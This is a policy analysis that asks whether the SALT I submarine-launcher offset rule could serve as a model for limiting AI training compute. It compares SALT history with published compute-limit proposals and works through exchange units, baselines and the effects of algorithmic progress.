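# Could the SALT I launcher offset rule be adapted to limit AI training compute?

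## The 1972 rule and the limits now proposed for AI computing power

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. The first round, SALT I, ran from November 1969 to May 1972 and produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) restricted the launchers for those missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force that October.

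A launcher is the silo, pad or submarine tube from which a crew fires a ballistic missile. The Interim Agreement largely froze the number of launchers on each side. The one exception was an offset rule, which permits new capacity only in exchange for old. Either country could add submarine launchers, up to a fixed limit, if it retired the same number of older launchers.

Since 2025, several research groups have drafted international limits on the computing power used to train AI systems. Another possible limit is an offset rule, under which a company or government could switch on new AI chips only if it retired old ones. Anyone drafting such a rule would have to settle the same questions the SALT negotiators faced: what to count, where the count starts, which old equipment earns credit, and how the other side can tell that retired equipment has stayed retired.

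### How the launcher offset worked

On land, Article I barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, though each could finish the silos already under construction. An introduction that accompanies the text of the *Interim Agreement* adds that this freeze in effect barred relocation too, since moving a silo means building a new one. Article IV allowed modernisation, so both sides could put new missiles into old silos, and a side understanding let them enlarge a silo's dimensions by 10 to 15 per cent. Article II banned the upgrade that most worried Washington, the conversion of launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9.

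Article III and a Protocol limited launchers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Each country could keep a baseline equal to the number of SLBM launchers it had in operation or under construction on the day of signature. Each launcher above the baseline had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type dating from before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. The Protocol also capped each country's total number of SLBM launchers, regardless of how many older launchers it retired, and its number of modern submarines.

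| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers: baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers: ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Additions possible through offsets | 54 | 210 |
| Maximum number of modern submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Land-based ICBM launchers at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618 |

The American ceiling was 54 above the baseline because the United States had 54 older ICBM launchers to trade in. The Soviet baseline of 740 included launchers still under construction, so the two delegations had to agree on the number because photographs alone could not establish it.

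If the Soviet Union had 740 submarine launchers and finished another submarine with 16 tubes, it could put the boat into service only by dismantling 16 older land-based launchers. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, still had to write the dismantling procedures. The exchange was one for one, regardless of the launchers' military value.

The offset rule kept each country's total number of launchers the same. If the United States had used its whole allowance, it would have gone from 1,054 launchers on land and 656 at sea to 1,000 on land and 710 at sea, keeping its total at 1,710. The Soviet total would have stayed at 2,358 if all the offsets had come from land. Each country could replace land launchers with submarine launchers but not the reverse, because Article I ruled out building new silos to replace submarine tubes. The Protocol also counted modern missiles towards the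 ceiling on any submarine that carried them, so neither navy could avoid the limit by refitting an old submarine with new missiles.

### Why the two sides accepted unequal numbers

On these figures the Soviet Union had 648 more launchers than the United States. The United States could accept this because the agreement did not limit much of its strength. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a fact sheet from a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that the agreement ignored bombers and did not address warhead numbers. The United States led in both. It had begun to fit missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the limit on launchers did not prevent this. The freeze on land-based launchers also required little of the Americans, who had no ICBM silos under construction.

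Moscow saw its larger number as compensation. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, and that if the allies went beyond the boats they had or were building, the Soviet Union could add submarines to match. He said these terms made up for only part of the strategic imbalance, and he singled out the American submarine bases outside the United States. Boats that sail from a base near their patrol area spend less time in transit, so fewer of them can do the same job. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning on 24 May. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day of signature, so the two governments signed the same numbers while disagreeing on the record about why they were fair.

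The agreement's short term made this inequality easier to accept. Both governments treated it as "a holding action", in the words of the introduction to the *Interim Agreement*. It was to last five years while they negotiated something fuller, and under Article VII its terms would not prejudice those of the next agreement, so neither side was conceding the inequality for good. The US Congress wanted to be sure of that. A joint resolution of September 1972 urged the President to seek a future treaty that would not hold American forces to levels below the Soviet ones, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a treaty profile from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Talks on that treaty, SALT II, began in November 1972 and were still going when the five years ran out on 3 October 1977. Ten days before the deadline, the United States announced that it would keep honouring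 the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union did too, and Moscow made a similar announcement two days later.

### Chips, clusters and the two meanings of "compute"

The closest equivalent to a launcher in AI is probably a chip. AI chips are processors that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks, and the largest AI projects use many thousands of them. A cluster is a set of these chips networked to work on one job. People in the field call these computing resources as a whole "compute".

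Developers use computing power for training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training usually begins with pre-training on very large general datasets, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of working. The same chip can do any of this work, whereas a missile tube can only launch missiles.

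Two units with nearly identical names measure the work. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a total: the number of single arithmetic operations in, say, a whole training run. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations that a chip or cluster can perform each second. They stand to each other as distance to speed:

*FLOP in a training run = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that rate achieved in practice × seconds*

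The rate is commonly measured in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips can also calculate with less precise 8-bit numbers, roughly twice as fast, and no cluster runs at its full rated speed. Any conversion from chips to FLOP therefore depends on assumptions about the number format and the fraction of the rated speed achieved.

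*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that connects the two units. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) if they ran on 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed. They would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours. A limit on the size of a cluster therefore also limits, in practice, the size of a training run, because a small cluster is too slow to finish a large one.

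### The limits now on paper

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit whose staff believe that AI far more capable than humans, if built with present methods, would probably cause human extinction. They have written a full draft treaty with commentary. They would prefer to restrict models based on their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They therefore use compute as a proxy, because it is fairly easy to define and measure, and a developer can estimate it beforehand.

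The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the treaty, many of which anyone can download. Only runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and on-site monitoring. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the training limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier as a buffer against better algorithms.

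Hardware provisions back up the training limits. Any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can enter. A "set" means chips that are in the same place, have fast links between them, or work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. New chips would be tracked from the factory onwards. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, where each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical staff. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most contentious provision. MIRI's *Summary* lists targeted cyber or military action against a project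 to build superintelligence as a last resort.

Other groups have proposed different limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, chip registries and legal limits that would let governments halt large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. The MIRI draft, the Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* are the four that give numbers. The table below follows that comparison, with cluster speeds converted into approximate numbers of H100s.

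| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
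| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and some proposals are more cautious than others. The table also makes the Pause Button limit look firmer than it is in the original. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

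Any fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a training run at the 10^24 limit two years from now could produce a model as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. MIRI would restrict research and let the technical body's director change thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. The SALT negotiators left a similar gap when they froze the number of launchers but let the number of warheads on each missile grow.

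Some drafts would also restrict the supply of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among the legal tools for a pause. The MIRI draft would stop production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, and may allow it to resume once they can. An earlier version of the treaty text, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises a complete ban on new AI chips as the alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Such a ban would mean losing whatever useful work those chips could have done.

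None of these measures limits a country's total number of installed chips in the way the launcher offset limited launchers. A cap on training runs lets a country carry out as many permitted runs as it likes, on as many chips as it can buy. A cap on cluster size does not restrict the number of clusters. A production quota slows the supply of new chips, but the installed total still rises unless old chips are retired at the same rate. Under the MIRI draft, the total could keep growing because chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval. An offset rule would hold the total at the baseline, or let it rise only to the ceiling, and let each side decide how to replace its equipment within that total.

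There appears to be no published proposal to make new AI chips conditional on retiring old ones, although the literature is new and scattered enough that one could have been missed. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in their eight sources into about thirty categories, none of which is an exchange of new chips for old. The closest proposal is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which describes a market in permits to compute. The market is meant to cut emissions from running AI models and to let smaller companies and universities profit from efficiency. It would put a price on use without requiring anyone to scrap hardware. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. An offset rule would need that provision, but the draft gives the chip's owner no right to a new one in return.

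### The politics in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, with no public mention so far of limits on chips or training. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while President Trump resisted curbs. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. In MIRI's sketch of how its treaty might come about, channels between senior officials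 are an early step, well before any negotiation over verifiable limits on training.

Companies have taken small voluntary steps. At the end of November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay proposing legislation. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced its most concrete passage, in which Amodei says Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay changes only one company's schedule and takes no chips out of service. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei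 wants in law. They include outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but none of the five headings is a limit on hardware.

The history before SALT suggests one obstacle to going further. In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both countries' strategic weapons. According to NTI, the Soviet Union rejected it because the United States was ahead. Negotiations on limits did not begin until late 1969. China would have a similar reason for reluctance today, since it has about 1.12 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

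## Choosing the unit and the exchange ratio

Under the Interim Agreement's offset rule, a party retired one old launcher for each new one. To apply this rule to chips, negotiators would have to decide what counts as one unit, because the chips companies buy today are several times faster than the ones they would retire. They would also have to set the exchange ratio, which is how much old capacity a party must retire for each unit of new capacity.

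### What one-for-one means for chips

Suppose Country A owns 1,000,000 H100s and 600,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip from 2020. It wants to switch on 200,000 B200s, the generation after the H100. Nvidia rates the versions used in eight-chip servers roughly as follows.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Speed of links to other chips | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 600 GB/s | 400 W |
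| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 180 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

By computing rate, an A100 is worth 0.315 H100-equivalents and a B200 about 2.275. Country A therefore starts with 1,189,000 H100-equivalents and wants to add 455,000.

If the rule counts chips, Country A will retire its slowest ones. When it replaces 200,000 A100s, worth 63,000 H100-equivalents, with the same number of faster chips, its computing rate rises by 392,000 H100-equivalents, or a third. The official count stays at 1.6 million chips.

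If the rule counts computing rate, Country A has to retire every A100 and about 266,000 H100s. It ends up with 934,000 chips that are together as fast as the 1.6 million it had before. The retired chips could draw up to 426 megawatts and the new ones draw 200, so even a strict exchange might appeal to a country short of power.

Other units fall between these two. The table assumes that Country A always retires the chips it will miss least.

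| Unit of exchange | What Country A retires | Change in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 200,000 A100s | +392,000 |
| Memory | 450,000 A100s | +313,000 |
| Electrical power | 500,000 A100s | +297,000 |
| Speed of links between chips | 600,000 A100s | +266,000 |
| Computing rate | 600,000 A100s and 266,000 H100s | none |

Total processing performance, a measure from US export rules, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as an alternative to FLOP and FLOP/s. For these three chips, it gives the same result as the 16-bit computing rate.

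### How a party could game each unit

A count of chips depends on what a manufacturer puts in one package. The B200 contains two large pieces of silicon that work as a single processor, and later designs could join four. The American company Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. Under a rule that counted chips, every party would want the largest packages it could get.

Computing rate is harder to game, but it still depends on which rating the parties use. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros. It sells a version of the B200 with a higher power limit, rated at about 2,500 trillion operations per second. If Country A bought that version and declared it at the lower rating, it would gain about 50,000 H100-equivalents without retiring anything to offset them. A manufacturer could also sell a chip whose speed is limited by software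 and remove the limit later.

A more serious weakness is that computing rate doesn't account for memory. US export controls have shown how quickly a manufacturer can adapt its chips to the measure a rule uses. When the 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links, Nvidia slowed the links and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800. After the rules changed in 2023 to focus on processing performance, it offered the H20, which runs at about 148 trillion operations per second, 15 per cent of an H100's rate. But the H20 has 96 GB of memory and can read it faster than an H100 can read its own.

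If the rule matched chips by computing rate, a party could retire one H100 and add 6.7 H20s. Together, the H20s would have about eight times the H100's memory and could read data from it about eight times as fast. This matters most for inference, where a chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. A party could therefore greatly increase its capacity to run copies of a finished model while keeping its total computing rate constant.

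If the unit were memory, a party could replace old chips that have plenty of memory with fast chips that have little, then keep some of the data in ordinary server memory, which would not be counted. A party could get around a limit on link speed by using external networking equipment or training methods that need less communication between chips.

Electrical power has the advantage of being partly visible to outsiders, through substations and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100s. However, the amount of computing per watt changes with each chip generation. On the ratings above, a B200 performs 1.6 times as many operations per watt as an H100 and 2.9 times as many as an A100. Under a constant power limit, a party could therefore increase its computing rate by replacing its chips with more efficient ones.

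The best choice is probably computing rate with memory as a second test, so each exchange would have to balance on both. Computing rate would decide the outcome in the Country A example, while the memory test would block the exchange in the H20 example. The MIRI draft treaty offers some precedent, since its 16-H100 threshold applies to memory as well as computing capacity. The drawback is that a party that wanted chips with a lot of memory would have to retire more than it would if only computing rate had to balance.

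### What the launcher count left out

The United States chose to count launchers because they were easier to monitor, not because they were the best measure of nuclear strength. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner to the Standing Consultative Commission, explained that American planning shifted from missiles to launchers around 1966 because satellites and other remote sensors could track launchers more readily.

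The drawback of that choice was that the count did not reflect what each launcher could do. NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973) reprints a statement to Congress by Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He pointed out that the agreement significantly limited only one quality of the launchers or missiles, the size of ICBM silos.

The US forces changed considerably within those limits. Moorer listed 230 Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads, and expected 550 by mid-1975 as the Air Force retired the single-warhead Minuteman I. Those 320 conversions would add 640 warheads without any new silos. The number of submarine launchers carrying Poseidon, another missile with multiple warheads, would rise from 320 to 496 by mid-1976, while the total number of American submarine launchers would stay at 656.

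In Moorer's figures, which side appeared to be ahead also depended on the unit. The Soviet Union led in launchers and total explosive power, while the United States expected to keep its lead in warheads for about five years. Converting American missiles to multiple warheads reduced their total explosive power because the new warheads were smaller. As far as US intelligence could tell, the Soviet Union had no operational missile with independently targeted warheads in early 1973. But its missiles could carry heavier payloads, so Moorer warned that it could narrow the gap in warheads without breaking the agreement.

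A rule that counted chips would have the same flaw as SALT I's count of launchers. A B200 does the work of about seven A100s, so replacing an A100 with a B200 would add compute without changing the count, much as putting a missile with several warheads into an old silo added warheads without adding a launcher.

### The silo limit and the SS-19

The negotiators did try to control missile size. To keep the Soviet SS-9 out of silos built for the smaller SS-11, the Americans proposed to classify as heavy any missile larger than the SS-11, which had a volume of about 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation refused.

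The two sides fell back on the limit of 10 to 15 per cent on the growth of silos. A silo could still gain about 52 per cent in volume by growing 15 per cent in both width and depth. The limit kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, but Graybeal told senators that it did nothing about the SS-19, a new missile of intermediate size, and that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it."

On the last day of the talks, the American delegation stated for the record that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile. The Soviet side did not agree. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, and American analysts needed some time to work out the missile's volume. In early 1975, the United States said in the Standing Consultative Commission that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the American statement.

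The United States had a weak case. The State Department conceded, in an account printed with the hearing, that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The Commission put the discussion aside because the SALT II negotiators were working on a definition of heavy missiles. They separated light from heavy missiles by launch weight and by throw-weight, the weight of the payload a missile can deliver. They used the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles, so the missile that had caused the dispute counted as light.

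This suggests that the parties should agree on conversion figures for chips before anyone retires any. A list could give each existing chip model a value in H100-equivalents and a value for memory. New chip models would be harder to rate, since a country that had already bought a million of them would have a strong interest in a low rating. One solution is to bar a party from switching on a new model until both sides have agreed on its rating, a rule the SALT negotiators did not adopt for missiles.

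Graybeal also argued that an exact limit sometimes helps the other side design around it, whereas general language leaves more room to challenge suspicious activity. An agreement on chips could use exact numbers for known models and a broader clause against designs whose main purpose is to score low on the agreed test. That clause would cause disputes about purpose, because a chip can be both a way around a rule and a useful product, as the H20 was.

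### A stock of chips and the work they do over time

Even with a perfect conversion table, a limit on the number of chips would not limit total training compute. A launcher limit restricts how many missiles a country can have ready to fire at one time, which is close to what the negotiators cared about. Training compute is a rate multiplied by time, so it can keep growing while the number of chips stays fixed. The same chips can finish one training run and start another, and a smaller set of chips can complete the same run if it has longer.

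Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s that achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed:

*10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 H100s for 100 days*

That is about 0.14 per cent of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 2.5 per cent of Country A's starting capacity. If the run could take a full year, about 8,000 H100s would be enough. To rule out such a run by limiting chip stocks alone, an agreement would have to push each country below that number, and no offset rule that starts from today's stocks would cut them nearly that far.

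Country A could instead put all 1,189,000 of its H100-equivalents into one project, which could in principle perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, forty times as much. Real clusters would perform less because so many different chips are hard to coordinate, but the limit on the stock would not prevent the attempt. An offset rule therefore could not replace a limit on individual training runs.

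Training runs below 10^26 FLOP can produce some of the most capable models in the world. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a December essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported from the essay.

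backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of these models used considerably less, and that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, to have used more. The figures also cover the training of each model and leave out the experiments that led up to it.

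Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said the company probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them. At 10^25 FLOP, the calculation above gives about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days, so a country could retire most of its chips and still have enough to train such a model.

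One alternative is to count computing work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record their computing in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and convert the total into H100-equivalents. On that measure, the 10^26 run takes about 70 million H100-hours, whether it uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. Country A's starting capacity provides about 10.4 billion H100-hours a year.

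A government could apply the offset rule to these hours instead of to chips, and let a company use a new cluster only if it ran its old ones less. This would deal with the problem of time, but it would lose much of the appeal of an offset rule, which is that inspectors can confirm once that an old chip is gone and then check occasionally that it has not come back. To enforce a limit on hours, someone would have to meter every chip all year.

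### Can the exchange ratio keep up with better algorithms?

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed stock of chips more useful each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then used a simple relationship between ability and training compute:

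*ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b*

Here *k* measures how much ability improves with more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in a family share a training method. The average *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of ability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

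This is twice the estimate that MIRI cites for its draft treaty, and it is very uncertain. The factor is four for one Llama family and twenty for another, and the full range is from one (no improvement) to fifty. When the researchers considered only the models with the most efficient algorithms, their central estimate was nine.

If the sixfold estimate is about right, better algorithms matter much more than loopholes in the exchange. The chip-for-chip rule let Country A increase its computing rate by a third. Better algorithms would give it an equivalent gain in about two months, or about three at MIRI's slower rate.

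An obvious response is to tighten the exchange ratio each year. Suppose the ratio starts at one for one, and after a year the parties must retire six H100-equivalents of old capacity for each one they add. To add its 200,000 B200s, Country A would then have to retire 2.73 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it owns. Even if it scrapped all its existing capacity, it could add only about 87,000 B200s.

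Country A would almost certainly keep its old chips and buy no new ones. Its stock would stay at 1,189,000 H100-equivalents, all of which would benefit from the new algorithms. An exchange ratio applies only when a party adds capacity, so a very high ratio amounts to a ban on new chips and doesn't reduce the number of old ones.

A smaller increase in the ratio might reduce the total more. At a ratio of 1.5, the same purchase would require Country A to retire about 682,000 H100-equivalents, and its total would fall by 19 per cent. Country A might accept this, because the B200s would need far less electricity than the chips they replaced. But the rate at which the stock shrank would depend on how quickly Country A chose to buy new chips, and no plausible rate of buying would offset a sixfold annual gain.

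To hold effective training compute constant, the parties would have to cut their chip stocks on a schedule, whether or not anyone bought new chips. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, Country A would have to fall from 1,189,000 H100-equivalents to 198,000 after one year, 33,000 after two and 5,500 after three. If it improved threefold a year, Country A could keep 44,000 after three years. Governments seem unlikely to accept either schedule or to agree on which estimate to use.

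A single ratio may also not suit training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains were the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If gains are in fact larger for larger runs, a single annual ratio would be too strict for small clusters and too loose for large ones.

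Some AI companies are considering limits on models instead of hardware. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers commit not to go below agreed levels of pre-training loss until they can understand and monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Pre-training loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, but not what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A limit on loss also gives a developer nothing to trade, so it could accompany an offset rule, but loss could not serve as the rule's unit.

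### What a limit on the stock would still do

There is still a case for limiting the stock, because a company uses its chips for much more than one final training run. It also runs experiments, trains models that it never releases, and operates the finished ones, and all of this work shares the same computing rate.

On the assumptions above, Country A could carry out about 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once before the exchange. The chip-for-chip rule would raise that number to 54, while an exchange at equal computing rate would leave it at 40. Country A could carry out any one of these runs in either case, but the number of attempts matters when developers do not know in advance which methods will work.

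Experiments may be the largest item. In an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing, Dean and Larsen assign about two-thirds to research and training that make models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. These are not measurements from a real company. If the proportions are roughly right, though, a company with a fixed stock would have to give up research to serve more customers, or the reverse. (It could also move chips from inference to training, which the stock limit would not prevent.)

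This could slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the stock limit over time. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the improvements Davidson describes show their full value only in large tests. McCandlish, who stressed how much recent progress came from algorithms, still called computing power an important foundation for AI research. He also expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up that research without larger training runs. Those systems need chips too, so a stock limit would restrict how many of them could work at once.

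Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, equivalent to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, which implies that a freeze on compute would remove a little less than half of the annual improvement. The reduction could be larger, because the algorithms in their data came from companies whose computing power was growing quickly. It could also be smaller, because an offset rule freezes a country's total compute but lets a developer spend a larger share of it on its best model.

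The number of deployed copies follows the stock more directly. If each copy of a model needs a certain amount of computing rate and memory, a country with a third more of both can run about a third more copies. Better software can reduce what each copy needs, but at any level of efficiency the stock limits the number of copies. This matters if the danger comes from the scale of use, for instance millions of AI agents working on cyberattacks or further AI research.

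How useful an offset rule would be therefore depends on which danger the parties want to prevent. If they fear that one training run will produce a system nobody can control, the rule offers little protection, and they need a limit on individual runs that they can lower as algorithms improve. If they worry more about the overall speed of research and the number of AI systems at work, a limit on the stock of hardware addresses the problem directly, provided that it counts computing rate and memory, not just the number of chips.

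## Agreeing the starting count and the ceiling

Once the parties have agreed on a unit, they need two numbers, a baseline and a ceiling. If the baseline is higher than what a party really has, that party can add the difference without retiring anything:

*free additions = baseline − actual starting stock*

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on the ceiling than on the starting count. By the last week of the talks, both were willing to accept a ceiling of 950 Soviet submarine launchers on 62 modern boats, but they were still arguing about the starting count after midnight on the day they signed.

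### How the negotiators arrived at 740

The CIA estimated that the modern Soviet fleet, including boats under construction, had 41 to 43 submarines with 608 to 652 launchers. About 100 more launchers on two older types of submarine, the G and H classes, brought the total to 708 to 752. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that 740 was "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the high end of this range.

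Smith gave a second reason for the starting count, working backwards from the ceiling of 950. American analysts were confident that the Soviet Union had 209 older ICBM launchers, for SS-7 and SS-8 missiles. If it reached the ceiling by trading in all of them, it must have started at 741, which the Americans rounded to 740. This was a believable count, and it meant that Moscow could reach the ceiling only by giving up all its older ICBMs.

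The Soviet negotiators started from 48 modern submarines. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that on 25 May Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, offered to write this into the Protocol as 768 launchers, 16 for each boat. Kissinger rejected 48 as the starting count. He said the Soviet Union would have 48 modern boats only after it had replaced its G- and H-class boats, and that replacements for its old ICBMs would then bring the fleet to 62. Smirnov was treating an intermediate figure in the American calculation as the number of existing boats.

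The figure of 16 launchers per boat was probably too high as well. Even 41 boats with 16 each would have carried 656 launchers, more than the top of the CIA's range, so some boats in the estimate must have had fewer. Kissinger's memoirs mention Soviet boats with 12.

The starting count determined how soon the Soviet Union would have to begin retiring launchers. If the count started at 48 boats, it could have built five to seven submarines beyond the American estimate before retiring any launchers. Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, had told Smith on 21 May that Congress would need to see some old boats retired before the Soviet fleet reached 62. He made the same point in Moscow, saying the US Senate would not approve a treaty that let the Soviet fleet grow for several years without retiring any old boats.

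The two sides then settled on 740 launchers without agreeing on which ones counted. When the Americans proposed the number on 19 May, they meant launchers on modern, H-class and G-class boats together. The Soviet draft applied it to "nuclear" submarines. This wording covered the nuclear-powered H-class boats but left out about 70 launchers on the diesel-powered G-class boats. Kissinger worked this out with Smirnov early that evening.

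| What the count covers | Launchers |
|---|---|
| American estimate, modern boats only | 608–652 |
| American estimate with H-class boats | 638–682 |
| American estimate with H-class and G-class boats | 708–752 |
| Protocol, nuclear-powered boats only | 740 |
| Soviet offer, 48 modern boats with 16 launchers each | 768 |

When the talks resumed at 11.30 p.m., Kissinger offered to leave the G-class boats out of the count as long as the Soviet Union did not put modern missiles on them. This compromise became the Protocol's rule that modern missiles count on any submarine that carries them.

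### How much of the baseline was free

Since the Protocol counted only nuclear-powered boats, the baseline should be compared with the American estimate of 638 to 682 launchers. The baseline was 58 to 102 launchers higher, or between 8 and 16 per cent. If the estimate was right, the Soviet Union could add that many modern launchers, roughly four to six submarines' worth, without retiring anything.

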